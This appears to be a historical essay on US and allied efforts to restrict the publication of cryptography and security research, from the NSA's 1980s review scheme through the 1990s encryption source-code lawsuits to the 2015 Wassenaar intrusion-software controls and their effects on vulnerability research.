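Inman wanted a law for cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government control information about nuclear weapons even when private citizens produce it. Congress was not interested. He had also called publicly for talks with academics, and the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The group first met in March 1980, and its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's chief lawyer and Davida.

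None of the outside members sought a security clearance, so they could not see the evidence that publication did harm. They assumed for the sake of argument that it did, and voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint before publication. They then rejected a compulsory version, partly because they had no way to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

Under the voluntary system recommended in 1981, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly with any request for changes, cuts or delay, and explain the request as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for an opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to follow the committee's opinion.

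Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge useful in a real system. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that it needed controls. His first point was strong. He had told Congress that cheap microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. Congress never made the review mandatory, so his fear of compulsion did not come true in the form he expected.

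By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that all parties were satisfied with how they settled both. Pierce nevertheless calls the scheme a failure, quoting a description of it as "all but officially ignored". That judgement seems too strong, because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. But the 46 submissions may be weak evidence of willingness to join a new scheme, because MIT was already routinely sending its cryptography papers to the NSA.

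The NSA was also dissatisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" result could spread before anyone could object, because journals received each paper at the same time as reviewers. Inman recalled to Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade and broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

### The Corson report and Directive 189

Scientists in other fields lost more to export controls in these years than cryptographers did. In February 1980 the Commerce Department made the organisers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. It admitted Chinese scientists who had already arrived, but only after every foreign participant promised not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc. In August 1982, according to Pierce, the government forced more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical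 engineering symposium in San Diego by threatening ITAR penalties.

Less than a month before the California conference, the Commerce Department had sent Congress a report arguing against monitoring scientific publications. It concluded that publication alone rarely transfers a technology, since foreign engineers also need know-how that companies keep to themselves. It also warned that scientists who feared censorship might avoid sensitive subjects. The argument about know-how fits aircraft engines or chip factories better than cryptography, where the paper may contain everything a programmer needs to implement the method.

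The National Academy of Sciences examined the question in 1982 in the Corson report, named after the study's chairman, Dale Corson. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) summarises the report as finding that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill science and weaken American technology enough to harm security. The report recommended limits on contract clauses that control scientific information. Wallerstein, who wrote its appendix on cryptography, doubted that other fields could easily copy the voluntary review, because cryptography was a tiny field that produced few troublesome papers, and the NSA understood the subject as well as the authors did.

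In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which made classification the normal means of restricting federally funded fundamental research. An agency that wanted to keep results secret had to classify them instead of relying on hints and informal limits. The directive made an exception for restrictions set by statute, so the arms export rules and the Invention Secrecy Act still applied. The fundamental research exclusion in today's EAR rests on the same principle. But the directive did not protect a scientist whose employer, rather than the government, blocked publication.

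### Merkle's paper at Xerox

By 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had stood silent at Cornell, worked for Xerox. He had written a paper on fast encryption in ordinary software, which mattered because most computers had no encryption hardware. Markoff reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (*New York Times*, 1989) that the NSA had asked Xerox to restrict the paper's circulation on national security grounds.

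Xerox then refused to let Merkle submit it to a journal. John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the NSA's request, wrote that Xerox sold a great deal to the NSA and that the agency had threatened to take its business elsewhere (*Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore 1989). He said no law stopped the company and called its choice a "business decision". His account is second-hand and partisan, but he wrote it on the day Merkle telephoned him with the news, and Markoff independently reported the agency's request.

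Gilmore had a copy of the paper and no contracts to lose. On 13 July he sent it over a computer network that reached more than 8,000 sites. Cunningham (1989) reposted Gilmore's notice in *the recent uproar*. In it, Gilmore stated that the paper could lawfully be sent to any country and cited the arms and commercial export rules.

Xerox's decision comes closest to over-compliance, though the company acted to protect a customer relationship rather than to avoid a legal penalty. The paper became public because someone outside the company already had a copy and was willing to defy the NSA.

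### Whether the threats chilled research

There is good evidence that the threats changed how cryptographers behaved. Merkle and Pohlig gave up their talks, one scientist refused a grant, and Adleman and Rivest accepted new conditions on theirs. In April 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no government harassment of researchers, but found that vague regulations created uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work".

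The documented losses are nevertheless small. They were mostly papers published late or presented by someone else, not research that disappeared. Unrecorded self-censorship may have made the true loss larger, but it did not stop the field. By 1984 universities across the country were teaching cryptography, and businesses were entering the market.

A fairly good explanation for the failure to stop publication is that authors could publish without the government's help. A mathematician needed no secret data or special equipment to invent a code, and a journal needed no permit to print it. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers barred from publishing would simply give 100 talks before submitting the paper. In each case where the NSA had real leverage, somebody needed something from the government. Davida and Nicolai needed patents, Adleman needed a grant, and Xerox needed the government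 as a customer.

Even RSA had some public funding, since Rivest developed it with an NSF grant that the NSA had reviewed and approved. In an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the NSA complained that the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". The history suggests that the NSA would have tried to block the grant if it had understood where the work would lead, so the field's independence was partly luck.

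The NSA had more success with the codes people used. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted for its own unclassified data and banks used widely. The NSA pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have. Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and lost. They were free to publish their criticism, but businesses still bought products that followed the standard.

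Inman was defending a real security interest. He told Congress in 1980 that the House Intelligence Committee had seen documented cases in which the country lost vital information through publication in the United States, but he could not describe them in public. Decades later he told Corrigan-Gibbs that academic cryptography had done less damage than he feared, because few people outside governments wanted strong codes at first. By then he was more worried about foreign theft of American secrets, such as parts of the design of the F-35 fighter. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how soon the researchers could supply codes to protect such information.

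## Encryption source code in court and in open-source projects, 1991 to 2000

By the end of the 1980s the NSA had largely failed to stop academics from publishing ideas about encryption, but export law still covered the programs that implemented them. During the 1990s three Americans went to court for the right to publish such programs, and prosecutors investigated a fourth for three years. Volunteers who wrote free software moved their encryption work to other countries. In January 2000 the government gave up most of its control over published encryption source code, although no final court ruling required it to.

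### How encryption software became a munition

After the Second World War nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, so the United States put encryption on its munitions list, the State Department's catalogue of items that needed an arms export licence. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how encryption stayed on the list long after banks and computer companies began to need it. By the 1990s the list covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", which, read literally, included a program for encrypting a private diary.

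When the Commerce Department licensed exports, it considered whether foreigners could buy a product elsewhere. The State Department did not have to consider this. Its licences also took weeks or months to get and had to name the customer. A company that sold through shops often didn't know its customers, and a programmer who gave a program away on the internet could not know who received it.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the Data Encryption Standard's 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long.

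American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to build separate domestic and export versions of their products, so American customers often got the weak export encryption too. Diffie and Landau argue that by then the government valued export controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for keeping strong encryption from foreigners.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), now called BIS. Despite this apparent relaxation, BXA denied encryption software the exclusions for published software and fundamental research. Scientists could post almost any other kind of program online without permission, but BXA defined posting an encryption program on the internet as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep it from leaving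 the country.

### Zimmermann and PGP

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer who was new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. PGP combined well-known methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, told The Irish Times that Zimmermann gave the program to friends as a political statement and wanted them to pass it around (*Zimmermann case dropped*). In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a system of discussion groups with readers in many countries.

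Exporting PGP required a licence, and federal prosecutors in San Jose spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the law. Charles Arthur wrote in the *Independent* that the maximum sentence was 51 months. Zimmermann said throughout that he had not put the program on the internet. The prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without giving a reason, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

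Since nobody was charged, no court decided whether posting a program from inside the country was an export under the arms rules, or whether an author was responsible for what his friends did with a copy. The prosecutor, William Keane, did not clarify either point. McCullagh (1996), in *Zimmermann case is dropped*, quotes him warning people against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export". Dubois, for the defense, gave much the same warning in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end*. Other programmers still did not know what they could safely do, though they had learned that the government might investigate them for years.

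Diffie and Landau suspect that the investigation ended because MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not objected. A jury might have wondered why it was a crime to post the same code on Usenet when bookshops could legally sell it. This is a guess, and the prosecutors may instead have been unable to prove who posted the program. Printing the code was also a practical way around the rules. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version of PGP, corrected the errors and released the program worldwide.

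### Karn's book and disk

Phil Karn, a network engineer at Qualcomm acting on his own behalf, tested whether export rules treated printed code differently from code on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that it had no authority over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code. The department classified the disk as a "defense article", which needed an export licence. He appealed twice within the department and had lost both appeals by June 1995.

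Karn sued, arguing that the distinction was arbitrary and violated his freedom of speech. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions about what counted as a munition, though they could still hear constitutional claims. He assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protects source code, then applied a test that the Supreme Court had devised in the case of a man who burned his draft card. Under this test, the government may restrict expression if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and goes no further than necessary.

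Richey found that the government wanted to control the disk because it would help foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, not because of any ideas the code might express. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the same ciphers from the book and the internet. Richey refused to weigh this, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort. That was true, but a foreign intelligence service could have hired someone to type in the code.

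In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back without reversing Richey, because the Commerce Department had taken over encryption export controls. Karn applied again, and Commerce turned him down. Karn reported in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (1999) that a new judge had granted him an evidentiary hearing, where the government might have had to defend its reasoning with facts. The January 2000 rule came before the hearing, and Karn let the court dismiss the case. In *The Applied Cryptography Case: Only Americans Can Type!* (2000), he wrote that he had not won, but added, "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". The courts never finally settled whether the government could treat the disk differently from the book, and Richey had expressly left open whether it could control the book too.

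### Bernstein and Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his own research. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short number from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Programmers use them for tasks such as checking that a file has not changed.

Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. Roughly, the sender and receiver use the hash function and a shared secret key to produce the same stream of unpredictable numbers, which the sender combines with the message and the receiver removes. The source code took up less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. But anyone could add a hash function that was free to export and get a cipher whose export was restricted.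 Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that he thought the government's distinction between hash functions and ciphers was absurd.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption algorithm. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the source code, his academic paper and a set of instructions in English. He exchanged letters with officials but could not find out what the rules covered. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department announced that the paper had not needed a licence.

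Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein against the State Department's rules in 1996 and against the Commerce Department's in 1997. The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion first addressed whether source code is expression. Programmers write it in a language that other people can read, and a program called a compiler must translate it into object code before a computer can run it. Cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, because a description in English leaves out details that matter. The government replied that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. Fletcher did not think this removed code's protection as speech. She pointed out that computers would soon obey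 spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

Fletcher then found that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. US courts rarely allow prior restraints without strict safeguards, and the export rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. Fletcher concluded that Bernstein and other scientists had been "effectively chilled from engaging in valuable scientific expression".

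The evidence for that conclusion was mixed. Bernstein's own case was strong evidence of uncertainty, and he supplied a statement from Peter Junger, a law professor who had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules. But to show that people in cryptography were censoring themselves, Fletcher quoted a passage about companies from the National Research Council's 1996 report on cryptography policy. The companies avoided criticising the export process in public because they needed licences from the people who ran it. This was a chilling effect, but on vendors' complaints rather than on research. Diffie and Landau write that most researchers ignored the law.

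Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought exporting source code was more like shipping a machine than making a speech, because most people who download an encryption program want to encrypt something and will never read the code. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, and would have let him argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone. This seems a reasonable way to distinguish Snuffle, an unfinished demonstration of an idea, from a finished product such as PGP. But each scientist would have had to bring a separate lawsuit, and Bernstein's had already taken four years.

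Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code. The government also had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately harm national security. Such harm might have justified even a prior restraint.

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the decision, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the rules before the rehearing took place, and the case went back to Patel.

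Bernstein then challenged the new rules, which still required cryptographers to notify the government. Justice Department lawyer Tony Coppolino said at an October 2002 hearing that the government would not enforce them against researchers working together at conferences, according to a press release in McCullagh (2002), *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. Patel relied on such assurances to dismiss the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She told Bernstein that he could return if the government made a concrete threat against him, and he promised to do so in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003). Bernstein could continue his work, but other researchers could rely only on a lawyer's statement in a case they were not part of.

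### Junger's website and his foreign students

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. He wanted to post encryption programs he had written on his website to show students how computers work. The rule on deemed exports also caused a problem in the classroom. According to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that he might not be allowed to accept foreign students. The appeals court's opinion gives no sign that an official ever told him to exclude anyone. If he had turned students away, it would have been because of how he interpreted the rules.

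Junger sued in August 1996, according to the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his programs, and it decided that four out of five came under the encryption controls. It also said he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence for an electronic copy if the text contained controlled code. He never applied for a licence.

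A district judge ruled against Junger in July 1998, holding that source code is mainly functional and that the First Amendment did not protect it. On 4 April 2000, all three judges at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*. They compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

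The judges said that a court should consider what code does when deciding whether the government has good reason to restrict it, and that national security can be such a reason. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. The evidence did not settle this, and the rules had just changed, so the judges sent the case back without deciding whether Junger could post his programs. Junger then settled, although he still had doubts about the new rules. LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* reproduces a statement in which he explained that he had not wanted to risk the victory he already had.

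After the Bernstein opinion was withdrawn, Junger became the leading appeals court decision holding that source code is protected speech. It protects researchers less than the Bernstein opinion would have, because the government can still restrict the speech if its reasons are good enough. Neither court said whether stopping the spread of encryption was a good enough reason. They also did not say whether the protection covers code that only a machine reads, which matters for model weights.

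### Open-source projects outside the United States

Open-source projects publish their source code and invite anybody to use or improve it. Programmers in several countries may work on the same file in a week, sending changes to a public mailing list. Under the rules of the 1990s, an American who posted an improvement to a cipher on such a list was exporting encryption. The project could not name its customers on a licence application and usually had no money for lawyers, so the simplest solution was to have foreigners write the encryption code.

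OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, could include strong encryption as a standard feature because Theo de Raadt ran the project from Calgary, and Canada placed no significant restriction on exporting freely available encryption software. The project looked for non-American cryptographers to write the encryption code. Early files of its code for encrypting internet traffic carry a note that John Ioannidis wrote the original in Athens in November 1995, which is a detail programmers don't usually record but which could matter legally for encryption.

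John Gilmore, who had circulated Ralph Merkle's paper in 1989, started a project called FreeS/WAN to encrypt traffic between Linux computers. It refused code from Americans, even small corrections, so that the American government would have no claim over the result. Gilmore, an American, could fund the work and argue for it but not contribute code. In Germany, Werner Koch wrote GNU Privacy Guard, a free replacement for PGP, after the American free software campaigner Richard Stallman urged European programmers to write one. Companies also recruited abroad. In 1999 RSA Security opened an Australian subsidiary and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, whose free encryption library was already used worldwide.

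Debian, a version of Linux assembled by volunteers, kept most of its encryption programs in a separate archive called "non-US", on a server outside the United States. Americans could download from it, but an American who uploaded a program to it would have been exporting. Users had to know that the archive existed and add it to their settings. Debian did not put encryption in its main archive until 2002, two years after the rules changed, partly because it first sought legal advice. Debian 3.0, released that July, was the first version with encryption in the main system.

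The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was slower still to include encryption. For years, anybody who wanted general encryption functions in the kernel had to download a separate "international" patch from abroad and apply it to each new version. The main developers added a common set of encryption functions to their experimental version in late 2002, and ordinary users got them in a stable release in December 2003. Export law was only one cause of this delay, which continued for nearly four years after the reform. The developers also disagreed on technical matters, and the kernel project, which had many American contributors, could not easily adopt FreeS/WAN because FreeS/WAN refused American code.

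These projects lost time and duplicated work, and Americans lost the chance to take part, but people still wrote strong encryption, and anyone who looked could find it. If the government's aim was to keep encryption from capable foreigners, the controls failed. They did better at a more modest aim that Diffie and Landau suggest, which was to limit how many people used encryption. An intelligence agency that listens to huge numbers of messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one. Encrypted messages stand out when few people encrypt, but they can overwhelm the system when many do, even weakly. Most users would never use an encryption program that they had to fetch from a foreign server or patch into the kernel themselves.

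Many web servers and browsers still supported the weak encryption built for export long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an attacker who controls part of the network tricks both sides of a secure connection into using 512-bit export-grade keys, which modern computers can break.

### The January 2000 rule and what remains of it

On 14 January 2000 BXA published *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which let companies export encryption products of any strength to most private customers after a technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet without review, provided they emailed BXA the address or a copy by the time of export and did not charge a fee or royalty for commercial products made from the code. BXA said this was partly to take account of the open-source approach to software, and estimated that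 a notice would take five minutes.

Two other provisions were important for volunteers. The rule still prohibited knowingly sending the code to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, but posting it where people in those countries could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there. Programmers could also help foreigners who were working with the code. In October 2000, a rule in the Federal Register (2000) gave the same treatment to free object code compiled from such source code, so projects could distribute ready-to-run programs.

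Debian set up its archive to send the notices automatically. Diffie and Landau thought a duty to notify might still be an unconstitutional restraint on publication, and they saw little use in it, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. For most projects, though, the rule required only an email that nobody had to answer, in place of a licence they could not realistically get.

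BIS has since removed most of that duty. Its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) rule ended the notices for published code that uses standard cryptography. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) quotes the agency's estimate that this would cut notices about publicly available encryption software by 80 per cent. Under BIS's *Encryption items* (2025), a programmer must still give notice by email if the published code uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. According to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, published source code is outside the EAR once any required notice has been sent.

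The remaining duty is only to email the government, but it falls on people who invent ciphers rather than those who use familiar ones. A student who invents a cipher like Snuffle is therefore more likely to have to send that email than a large software company is. BIS still maintains in the 2025 text that the government controls encryption software for what it does, regardless of any information it conveys. Fletcher rejected that argument in 1999, but her opinion no longer has legal force.

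### Why the government gave way

Industry pressure probably explains the timing and breadth of the reform better than the lawsuits do. In 1996 members of Congress began introducing bills, later known as SAFE, to loosen the controls. The early bills had nowhere near enough votes to override the President's promised veto. By 1999 a SAFE bill had passed all five House committees that dealt with it and was on its way to a vote. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. By acting first, the administration kept the power to write the rules and to change them later.

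The administration had been loosening the controls for some time. During 1997 and 1998, it allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys and read encrypted messages. In September 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products more generally, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

Experts had also weakened the security argument. The National Research Council had concluded in a 1996 study that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm, and had recommended looser export controls. Thirteen of the sixteen panel members held security clearances, so officials could not easily say that the panel had not seen the secret evidence, as they could about the academics who considered the question in 1980. The administration did not change its policy immediately, but its opponents in Congress could now cite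 the report.

The court cases may explain part of the reform. Gore's announcement came four months after Fletcher's opinion. *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (FindLaw, 1999), a lawyer's commentary from that May, had predicted that the ruling would force the government to rethink its whole approach if it survived. Diffie and Landau believe that officials feared losing in the Supreme Court. But Fletcher's reasoning was about source code, whereas most of the new rule was about commercial products, which companies usually sold as object code. The lawsuits more likely explain the rule's special treatment of published source code. Software companies had less need of that exemption because they wanted to sell finished products, while the government could use it to end two constitutional cases that were going badly.

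The availability of encryption abroad had been an argument against the controls since at least 1994, when Karn asked about his disk, so it cannot by itself explain why the government relented in 1999. The argument became stronger as the market grew and American companies feared losing sales to European and Asian rivals. In 1998 the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. But each country applied the agreement as it saw fit. Reports that American intelligence was intercepting European commercial communications then made European governments more supportive of strong encryption.

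Competition from abroad had its clearest effect after the main reform. In its January 2000 rule, BXA promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and other partners. The EU did so in June, and the White House announced matching changes within about a month.

Diffie and Landau's account is informed but not neutral. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted the controls removed, and Diffie had joined a brief in support of Bernstein. They still give industry and the internet more credit than the litigation, and the sequence of events supports that view. The reform also lasted. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but no other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea.

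## Controls on intrusion software and security research, 2013 to 2022

More than ten years after the United States relaxed its encryption rules, governments agreed to control some hacking tools. Security researchers often need the same tools as criminals to find flaws in computer systems before criminals do, so this is the closest earlier case to red-teaming an AI model. In 2015 companies and researchers warned the US government that its proposed version of the control would cripple their work. It never came into force, so most of the American evidence consists of predictions. The best-documented losses happened in Britain and Japan, which had already adopted the control.

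### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its 2013 entry

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, keeps a common list of weapons and of civilian technology with military uses. By 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia, Japan and almost every EU country. Members change the list by consensus, usually each December, and then write the changes into their own laws. The arrangement cannot force them to do so, and the same entry can work differently from one country to another.

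The Arab Spring showed that repressive governments were using software from Western companies to spy on dissidents, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Privacy International, a campaign group, and others pressed the British government to restrict the sales. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to list tools connected with "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic. The listing of monitoring systems later drew far fewer objections. Wolf (2016), the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, told Congress in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* that the members had in mind products such as the hacking software of Hacking Team in Italy, FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France.

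A program counts as intrusion software only if it avoids detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or defeats a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or change another program's normal execution path so that it runs instructions from outside.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or security flaw, often by changing the path a program follows. For example, if a program does not check the length of a file before opening it, an attacker can make a file that overflows its space in memory and overwrites the address of the program's next instruction. The program then jumps to the attacker's instructions. Modern computers make this harder by refusing to run data as code and by randomizing where code and data sit in memory. The notes to the definition of intrusion software list both techniques as protective countermeasures,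 so an exploit that works on an up-to-date computer will usually meet the definition, whether a spy or a tester wrote it.

The members controlled products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself because, Wolf explained, anyone with an infected computer might otherwise export it by accident, perhaps by forwarding an email. Spyware companies sell the controlled kind of product to police forces. But a firm that tests its clients' defences may use a product that launches exploits in much the same way, and a researcher who explains how she built an exploit may be passing on technology for developing one.

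Just Security, a law and policy site, reported that people involved in the negotiations had wanted to restrict commercial surveillance systems, not researchers' exploits. The controls' wording did not distinguish between the two because it described what the code does. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that governments had not previously regulated vulnerabilities and exploits, so researchers had little experience of export law.

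### The US proposal of May 2015

BIS usually writes Wassenaar changes straight into its rules. Wolf told Congress that this time officials asked for comments first because they feared the changes would accidentally damage American cyber defence. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the draft published in the Federal Register on 20 May, proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than for work on behalf of the US government. BIS promised to look favourably on exports to US companies' subsidiaries in most countries, to some of their commercial partners, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

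The draft named penetration testing products, which testers use to attack a network with its owner's permission. BIS would also refuse licences by default for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, and a rootkit hides beneath the operating system's normal controls. McGuire (2016), of the security company Symantec, argued in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that this policy would obstruct the most urgent work, since most of the flaws penetration testers discover are zero-days. She added that ordinary antivirus software hooks into the operating system much as a rootkit does.

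Vulnerability reports could come under the control on technology, which BIS said included proprietary research on exploiting computers. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, so that it can prepare a fix before criminals find out. The maker often needs to know how an exploit works, as well as where the flaw is. BIS tried to reassure researchers with answers on its website, but EFF (2015), a digital rights group, pointed out that two of them conflicted. According to one, a researcher didn't need a licence to send a maker working code that demonstrated a flaw, but according to the other, information on preparing an exploit for delivery came under the control.

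The draft put a heavier burden on private disclosure than on publication, although private disclosure is the more careful way to handle a dangerous finding. Because the draft excluded published information, a researcher could post an exploit publicly without a licence, but might need one to explain it privately to the foreign company that could fix the flaw.

Because of the deemed export rule, even colleagues in the same office might need a licence to talk. Goodwin (2016), a Microsoft lawyer, illustrated the wider problem in *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin* with a type of event that she said occurred more than 1,000 times a year. A researcher in Switzerland reports a possible flaw and sends code to demonstrate it. The American employee who receives the report wants help from a Polish colleague in Britain, but might first need a licence, which would take six to ten hours to apply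 for and about 30 days to get. The team might then need more licences to show its test code to the developers writing the fix, depending on their nationalities.

### Predictions in the comments

BIS received 264 comments by the Federal Register's count, though BIS later put the number at almost 300. Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Commenters objected that the definition covered defensive products, that licensing would burden legitimate work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The comments are good evidence of wide industry opposition to the draft, but not of how much research it would have stopped.

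Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, predicted that the company would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, because its staff discuss flaws across many countries in emails, bug trackers and conversations. Microsoft expected to need hundreds or thousands. Both companies wanted changes to the control. BIS had said it expected to issue broad licences for certain users and destinations, so one licence might have covered many exchanges. But a broad licence for Google would not have helped an independent American researcher who wanted to report a flaw to a company abroad.

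In *Testimony for the Record*, Mulholland (2016), of the software company VMware, described a real case. A researcher in Poland, whose parent company was in the Netherlands, had reported a serious flaw to VMware within the past year. VMware's managers for the case were in the United States and Canada, its engineers in India wrote the fix, and some of its staff in the United States were foreign nationals. Mulholland counted at least five licences that the exchange would have required. He thought the researcher would probably have kept quiet rather than apply for them, and that such reports would stop.

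His own evidence casts doubt on that forecast. According to Hinck, the EU had added intrusion software to its control list in 2015, yet VMware still received the Polish report. More than half of the outside reports VMware received that year came from people in Wassenaar countries. In *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, Van Diepen (2016) of the State Department told the same hearing that most other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy".

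Some of those reports may have come from Americans, whom the control did not yet cover, and Mulholland did not say whether the total had fallen. Still, if the control had had the effect he feared, he should have been able to point to reports that European researchers had abandoned. A plausible explanation is that many European researchers had not heard of the control or did not think it covered bug reports. The lack of controversy may therefore reflect light enforcement more than good drafting, and researchers could not be sure that enforcement would stay light.

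### Documented losses

The clearest loss was HP's withdrawal from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money by breaking into phones. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought every flaw contestants demonstrated and immediately gave the details to the affected company. In September 2015 it was reported that HP would skip that November's contest in Japan. HP manager Jewel Timpe told Threatpost, a security news site, that the company had found no clear way to get licences in real time, as the contest required. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* reported that HP had spent more than $1 million researching the rules. Timpe would not confirm the figure, but the contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, vouched for it.

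HP had sponsored the sister contest in Vancouver that spring and planned to return the next year. Timpe and Ruiu both said Canada's version of the control was much clearer than Japan's. Since both countries implemented the same Wassenaar entry, the way Japan applied it seems to have mattered at least as much as the entry itself.

Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called HP's withdrawal the first real research casualty of the new wording. It left him without his main sponsor and the phone makers without HP's arrangement for telling them about flaws immediately. But he was still inviting talks for the conference and said that the contest would continue, so Goodwin's later statement to Congress that a security conference in Japan had been cancelled overstates what happened.

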